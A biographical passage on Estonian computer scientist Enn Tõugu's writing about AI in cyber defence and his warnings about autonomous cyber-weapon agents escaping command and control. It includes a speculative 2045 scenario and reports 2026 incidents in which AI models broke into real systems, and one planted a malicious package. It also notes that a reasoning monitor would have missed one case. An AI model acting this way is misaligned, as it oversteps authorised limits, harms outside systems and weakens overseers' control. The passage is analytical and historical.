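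### The 2011 survey

Tõugu gave his fullest account of AI in security in *Artificial intelligence in cyber defence* (2011), an eleven-page survey with 43 references. He presented it in June 2011 at CCDCOE's third International Conference on Cyber Conflict in Tallinn, which drew more than 380 experts. He was also one of the proceedings' three editors, according to the entry *3rd CyCon 2011* in the computer science publication index dblp.

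In the survey, Tõugu argued that people cannot defend networks without a great deal of automation, because events move too fast and involve too much data. He also argued that conventional programs with fixed algorithms cannot keep up with attacks that constantly change. He concluded that defenders need methods from artificial intelligence, which make software more flexible and able to learn. This conclusion depends mostly on the second claim, because a conventional virus scanner is fast and fully automatic but recognises only what its makers have already described.

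Tõugu sorted the methods into seven groups: neural nets, expert systems, intelligent agents, search, machine learning, data mining and constraint solving. The list is more useful as a guide to the available tools than as a theory of the field, because the groups overlap. Neural nets are a form of machine learning, for example, and data mining grew partly out of it.

Tõugu considered neural nets the most useful in practice. A neural net consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. By 2011 researchers were using them to detect and prevent intrusions, especially at the perimeter of a network, where traffic enters from outside. They had also proposed using them to recognise denial-of-service attacks, worms, spam and hijacked computers, and to classify malicious software. Tõugu attributed their popularity to their speed, particularly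 on special hardware or graphics processors.

He relied on published literature, which does not establish how well the neural nets worked on a busy network. Because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million connections in a day are attacks, and that a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless connections. It will find 99 attacks and raise almost 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A person or another program then has to decide which alarms matter.

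Tõugu used the term "intelligent agents" for software that takes initiative, communicates, makes some decisions and acts on them. The evidence for them came from simulations in which groups of cooperating agents defended a network effectively against denial-of-service attacks from many computers at once. He thought it possible in principle to build a "cyber police" of agents that move from one computer to another. It would need the cooperation of internet providers and an infrastructure that attackers could not enter, and legal and commercial problems would have to be solved first. Securing the infrastructure may be the hardest part, because anyone who broke into it would control software with the right to act on other people's machines.

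Security software often used search without anyone calling it AI, as with the dynamic programming in the graded security system. Tõugu also recommended methods from game-playing programs, since attack and defence resemble a game between two opponents. One of these, alpha-beta search, saves time by ignoring moves that cannot be the best. Suppose a defender knows that one response will limit the damage to three hours of lost service. If the attacker could reply to a second response in a way that causes five hours of lost service, the defender can reject that response without studying the attacker's other replies.

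Learning without labelled examples suited the large logs that network equipment produces, because marking every entry as harmless or hostile would take too long. Constraint solving, the subject of his 1994 volume, could help analyse a situation and choose a response.

Tõugu considered these choices the unsolved part of the problem. A commander or security manager has to understand what is happening, weigh the possible responses and draw on many kinds of knowledge. He thought neural nets were poorly suited to this and expert systems were the most promising. His own example was the graded security system, which helped with planning before an attack. For decisions during an attack, he wanted much larger knowledge bases, divided into modules and arranged in a hierarchy, as in his earlier papers. He saw a military use for these knowledge bases in command and control, where automated handling of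 knowledge would let leaders assess a situation faster than their opponents.

He acknowledged that such knowledge bases would require considerable investment. Rules are easier to change than a conventional program, but people still have to write them. If attacks change too quickly for programmers to keep up, as he argued, they may well change too quickly for the experts who maintain the rules.

Looking some decades ahead, Tõugu thought that defenders should perhaps not limit themselves to AI for narrow tasks. He mentioned the view that artificial general intelligence, with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive around the middle of the century. He also mentioned warnings from the Singularity Institute, an American research organisation, about machines whose intelligence grows ever faster. He did not ask his readers to accept either, but argued that defenders would need better AI than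 attackers whatever happened.

The survey's premise has lasted better than its choice of methods. *Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques / Applications in Cyber Defense* (Şeker, 2019), written at the same centre eight years later, starts from the same two claims in very similar words. But neural nets have since spread far beyond the recognition tasks for which Tõugu recommended them. In 2026 defenders use large language models, which are neural nets trained mainly on text, to search code for weaknesses, explain alerts and suggest responses. These models now do much of the work he expected of expert systems, and they learned most of their knowledge from existing documents rather than from rules entered by experts. Decision support is a smaller problem than it was in 2011, but it remains a problem because the models' advice can still be wrong.

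## Warnings about cyber weapons that plan for themselves, and last years, 2012–2020

The 2011 survey treated intelligent agents mainly as a help to defenders. A year later, at CCDCOE's fourth International Conference on Cyber Conflict in Tallinn, Tõugu gave a paper on what could go wrong with them. It dealt with command and control, which means setting goals, giving orders and monitoring how people carry them out. He argued that armed forces would soon have to apply it to software as well as people. Cyber weapons were turning into agents that receive a general goal from a commander and plan the details themselves, which makes their behaviour hard to predict.

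Tõugu described command and control as a loop in which a controller sets off some behaviour, receives information about its effects, and adjusts. A thermostat works this way and needs only the temperature. In a military operation, the information concerns a whole situation, and making sense of it can be a hard intellectual problem. An adversary can also interfere with any link in the loop. Tõugu's example was an American RQ-170 drone that Iran reportedly captured in 2011, possibly by feeding it false GPS data.

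His evidence that weapons were becoming agents was mixed. Botnets, networks of hijacked computers under remote control, were highly automated by 2012, but he admitted they still worked in a simple way. His best example was Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged industrial equipment in Iran. He said it analysed its surroundings and planned its actions. Stuxnet did select its target very carefully, but it followed a procedure its makers had worked out beforehand, so "planning" overstates what it did. It met his loose definition of an agent but lacked the more advanced features on which most of his warnings depend.

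### Beliefs, desires and emotions

One of these features was the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which computer scientists took from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. An agent's beliefs are its picture of the current situation, and its desires are the situations it should bring about. The agent compares the two to find possible goals. The goals it decides to pursue are its intentions, and for each it takes a plan from a library or constructs a new one.

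An agent protecting a hospital's booking website might believe that the site is slow and that most of the requests come from a single network. Its desire is a site that patients can use. The difference between this belief and this desire gives it the goal of reducing the load, and it forms the intention to block the busy network. If the library has no plan for this, the agent has to find a sequence of steps from its beliefs to its goal. Tõugu had been working on such problems since SMP.

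The other feature was declarative reflection, in which an agent plans with a model of its situation that includes a model of itself. Tõugu had published on it in 1996 with M. Addibpour, his co-author on the steam boiler. Suppose the booking agent runs on the same server as the website. A plan that begins by restarting the server would stop the agent before the second step. An agent with a model of itself can foresee this and choose another plan. Tõugu thought such a model could be the basis of "a kind of consciousness", but he warned against assuming that agents with these features would follow the laws of human behaviour.

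He also expected later agents to have something like emotions, and gave a simple mathematical model of them. An agent has many priorities, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, which it uses to select goals, react to events and interpret what it receives. The designer sorts these into k groups (k much smaller than n), so that the priorities in each group depend on the agent's state s in a similar way. A few functions, f₁(s), f₂(s), …, fₖ(s), one for each group, can then set all the priorities, and each function plays the role of an emotion.

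Suppose the booking agent has a level of alarm, s, between 0 and 1. Its priority for blocking suspicious traffic is 10s, and its priority for keeping the site open to everyone is 6(1 − s). When s is 0.2, these priorities are 2 and 4.8, so the agent leaves the site open. When s is 0.5, they are 5 and 3, so it starts blocking. The same rise in s would also change every other priority in the two groups. This design is simple, but it lets one mistaken reading of s alter many decisions at once.

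### The dangers and his remedies

Tõugu thought misread commands might be the most common danger and, in principle, the easiest to avoid. He advised keeping the command language as simple as possible and verifying the protocol, the rules by which commander and agent exchange messages. Messages in a fixed format are safest, because richer languages raise questions of meaning. But a short command leaves more for the agent to decide. For example, "Keep the site available" is easy to transmit correctly but does not specify whether the agent may turn away some patients to serve others.

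Tõugu worried more about agents misunderstanding a situation. The rush of requests to the hospital might be an attack, or it might come from thousands of patients on one mobile network who have just been invited to book a vaccination. An agent that mistakes these patients for attackers will carry out a sensible plan against the wrong people. Tõugu considered such mistakes difficult to avoid because cyberspace contains many systems that an agent's designers do not know. He recommended limiting agents to known platforms, testing their situation awareness carefully and combining it with that of people. Limiting the platforms suits defenders, who know their own networks, but is much less practical for an offensive weapon, which has to work in someone else's.

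He developed this part of the argument in *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons* (2013), a paper for a conference in San Diego. He called situation awareness a key factor in the safety of cyber weapons, analysed known cases of misbehaviour and predicted new ones. He traced the risk to misunderstood commands and misinterpreted situations. Neither cause requires agents with emotions or consciousness, so the argument was less speculative than that of the 2012 paper.

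Tõugu had no real remedy for badly set priorities. He compared an agent that raises its priorities because of a false alarm to a person who panics at an imagined threat, and he thought it would be very hard to foresee every combination of priorities that might arise. A designer could limit the effect of any single alarm, but the agent would then respond more slowly to some real attacks.

Tõugu expected most agents to work in groups, negotiating among themselves how to reach a commander's goal. This would weaken control over each one. He suggested that an agent destroy itself if it lost contact with its commander and went a certain time without orders. He also proposed sending emergency messages to all agents at once, and possibly building in back doors and a means of forced destruction.

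An enemy can exploit these measures. Jamming the link for long enough disarms the weapon, and someone who finds the back door may be able to take the weapon over. In the same paper, Tõugu described how American authorities, acting under a court order in 2011, took over the servers of the Coreflood botnet and sent shutdown commands to the infected computers. He thought this showed how easily control servers can be taken over. Self-destruction also creates a problem when an agent has declarative reflection. If the agent can foresee its own destruction and still has a goal to reach, it may look for a plan that avoids being destroyed, unless its designers have ruled this out. Tõugu did not discuss combining self-destruction with declarative reflection.

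The danger specific to groups was that agents might form coalitions that no commander wanted. People might not notice in time, because they could observe only part of the communication between agents. Tõugu proposed carefully choosing constraints on what agents may do. He compared these to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being.

### Constraints that nobody can verify

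His general advice was also strict constraints and careful testing. But he wrote in the same paper that users could not in practice prove an intelligent cyber weapon safe by formal methods, and that it would still be impossible to verify whether agents obeyed the constraints. For example, twenty agents with twenty possible states each have about 10²⁶ combinations, and a computer that checked a million of these every second would need more than three trillion years. Formal methods can often avoid checking combinations one by one, but they need a precise description of the environment, which designers of these agents would not have.

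So the constraints are weaker than the word "strict" suggests, though some are weaker than others. A rule against damaging civilian systems depends on the agent recognising them, so it fails when the agent misunderstands its situation. A rule that the agent may send data only to ten listed addresses is more reliable, because a separate program can enforce it whatever the agent is planning, and that program is small enough for engineers to check. Tõugu did not make this distinction, although his advice to confine agents to known platforms comes close to it. Rules that can be enforced this way also take away much of the freedom that makes an agent useful, and military users may not accept that.

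### From 2030 to 2045

The paper ends with a story about what might happen if designers neglect these problems. The story is adapted from one in *When computers become too smart* (2012), in which Tõugu considered how a collection of agents might do harm without anyone intending it.

By 2030 in the story, several countries have autonomous weapons with BDI and declarative reflection, and botnets have become armies of artificial fighters that seriously damage infrastructure until defenders build their own groups of agents. The defending agents can communicate better than the attackers, who have to hide. To increase this advantage, their designers give them more autonomy, including the ability to set new goals. The arrangement is convenient, and most people start to pay less attention to security.

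By 2045 the agents have their own desires and priorities, governed by something like emotions, and people find them difficult to control. The agents start a cyber conflict. Everyone knows which country the defending agents belong to, but the attackers seem to be a coalition from several countries, and it takes a lot of diplomacy to clarify what happened. The danger of further hostile coalitions remains.

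Tõugu called the scenario rather extreme and meant it as a warning, not a forecast. The early part is more convincing, because nobody in it wants uncontrollable software and each extension of autonomy is a reasonable answer to the last attack. The later part requires agents to develop purposes of their own, and he did not explain how they would. The designers of a BDI agent supply its desires, and choosing new goals to achieve an assigned one is not the same as having its own purposes. It is also unclear why agents from rival countries would find it useful to cooperate.

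AFP's report, *Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'* (2012), called such weapons "virtually unstoppable" and quoted Tõugu as saying that autonomous agents might become very hard to control and start conflicts themselves. It did not mention that his story was set decades in the future. Another speaker, the American cyber defence expert Kenneth Geers, told the same audience of about 400 that propaganda was still the most powerful weapon in cyberspace.

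### General intelligence and learning

Tõugu distinguished his scenario from artificial general intelligence. For the wider dangers of AI, he referred readers to a 2008 chapter on AI as a factor in global risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. But he rejected what he saw as the assumption behind the institute's view, that programs would learn without supervision and their knowledge would then grow explosively. Unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, already worked for finding patterns in data, but he saw no sign that it would lead to a conceptual understanding of the world in the foreseeable future.

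This judgement turned out to be wrong fairly quickly. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, by predicting what comes next. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could answer some questions and summarise articles without specific training in either. Its successors explain concepts, write programs and plan long tasks in almost every field. The success of language models does not settle whether Tõugu was also wrong to doubt explosive growth.

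In 2012 Tõugu gave a talk in Bergen to Academia Europaea, which had elected him a member two years earlier. The talk's abstract, *Emerging Threats in Cyber Space*, predicts that the cyber weapon of the future will very probably be an autonomous agent with some ability to plan. He complained that security research mainly reacted to threats after they appeared, and wanted researchers to turn from protecting data and protocols to threats at the level of knowledge. He assumed that computers would move from processing data to processing knowledge, and that their intelligence would grow in the same way as hardware performance. If that meant doubling every two years, intelligence would increase more than 90,000-fold between 2012 and 2045. There is no unit for measuring such growth, so the assumption is more useful as a reason to prepare early than as a basis for predicting dates.

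The mistake about learning does not undermine Tõugu's main warning, which requires only that agents can plan. If anything, it makes the warning more urgent, because capable agents arrived sooner than he expected. But it does affect the remedies, because he had in mind knowledge-based software that stored its beliefs and goals in a form engineers could read. A language model does not store them this way, and its written reasoning may not match what determines its actions.

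### Later agents

Others pursued the idea of defensive agents. In 2018 a NATO research group published a reference architecture for software that would defend military computers largely on its own and would be able to make plans and negotiate with other agents.

A closer comparison involves AI models under test rather than weapons. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models entered real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a fictional target and said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. In each run, the models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours and chose their own steps towards the goal.

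In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task, and they were much more likely to recognise it as real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs of reality, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

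Tõugu feared misunderstandings of this general kind, but he attributed them to environments too complex or unfamiliar for the agent, which does not quite fit this case. The model had the evidence but discounted it, and Anthropic concluded that its reasoning was biased in favour of continuing the task. In BDI terms, the goal had affected the beliefs. More information would probably have helped less than Tõugu assumed. Copies of the model that saw the evidence without the task did better, which suggests having a separate system judge the situation. That would be closer to the BDI design, which keeps situation awareness apart from planning.

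Another incident looks more like a misread command. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but took the company to be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In a third case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An agent's inability to report a problem or stop is a good argument for Tõugu's model of command and control, in which communication goes both ways.

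The incidents also bear on his remedies. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which supports his doubts about verification. One of its newer monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. A simple external constraint would have done better. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. But such a constraint works only if people set it up correctly, which they had not done here.

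These events lacked much of what the 2045 scenario described. Each run involved a single model, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Tõugu saw the danger in agents that pursue their own desires, whereas the models in 2026 did harm by pursuing too narrowly a goal that people had given them.

### Last years

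In 2017, the year after he retired, Tõugu received the Estonian national science prize for long and productive work in research and development. He and Gennadi Vainikko, the other lifetime achievement laureate of 2017, spoke at the annual general assembly of the Estonian Academy of Sciences on 19 April, according to the Academy's yearbook (2018).

For the volume on that year's prizes he wrote a 23-page autobiographical essay, *Asja armastaja pihtimused, ehk, Kuidas ma olen teadust teinud ja seda rakendanud* (2017), based on his memoir *Elu nagu etendus* ("Life Like a Performance"). The essay's title means roughly "Confessions of a lover of the subject, or how I have done science and applied it". It is also a pun, because *asjaarmastaja*, written as one word, means "amateur".

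He continued to write for *Akadeemia*, an Estonian monthly. In 2018 it published his essay *Teadmised sisalduvad ainult andmetes* ("Knowledge Is Contained Only in Data"), on the relation between knowledge and data, which he had contrasted in Bergen. He also returned to the beginnings of Estonian computing in *Arvutid toodi Eestisse õhinal* ("Computers Were Brought to Estonia Eagerly", 2020). The people he wrote about included Ülo Kaasik and Grigori Mints.

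Tõugu died on 30 March 2020, aged 84, after a long illness. Estonia was then in a state of emergency because of the COVID-19 pandemic. His colleagues at Tallinn University of Technology and the Academy later invited friends and partners to a memorial event in the Academy's great hall, which people could also attend online. The essay on the first computers appeared after his death, in the fifth issue of *Akadeemia* for 2020.
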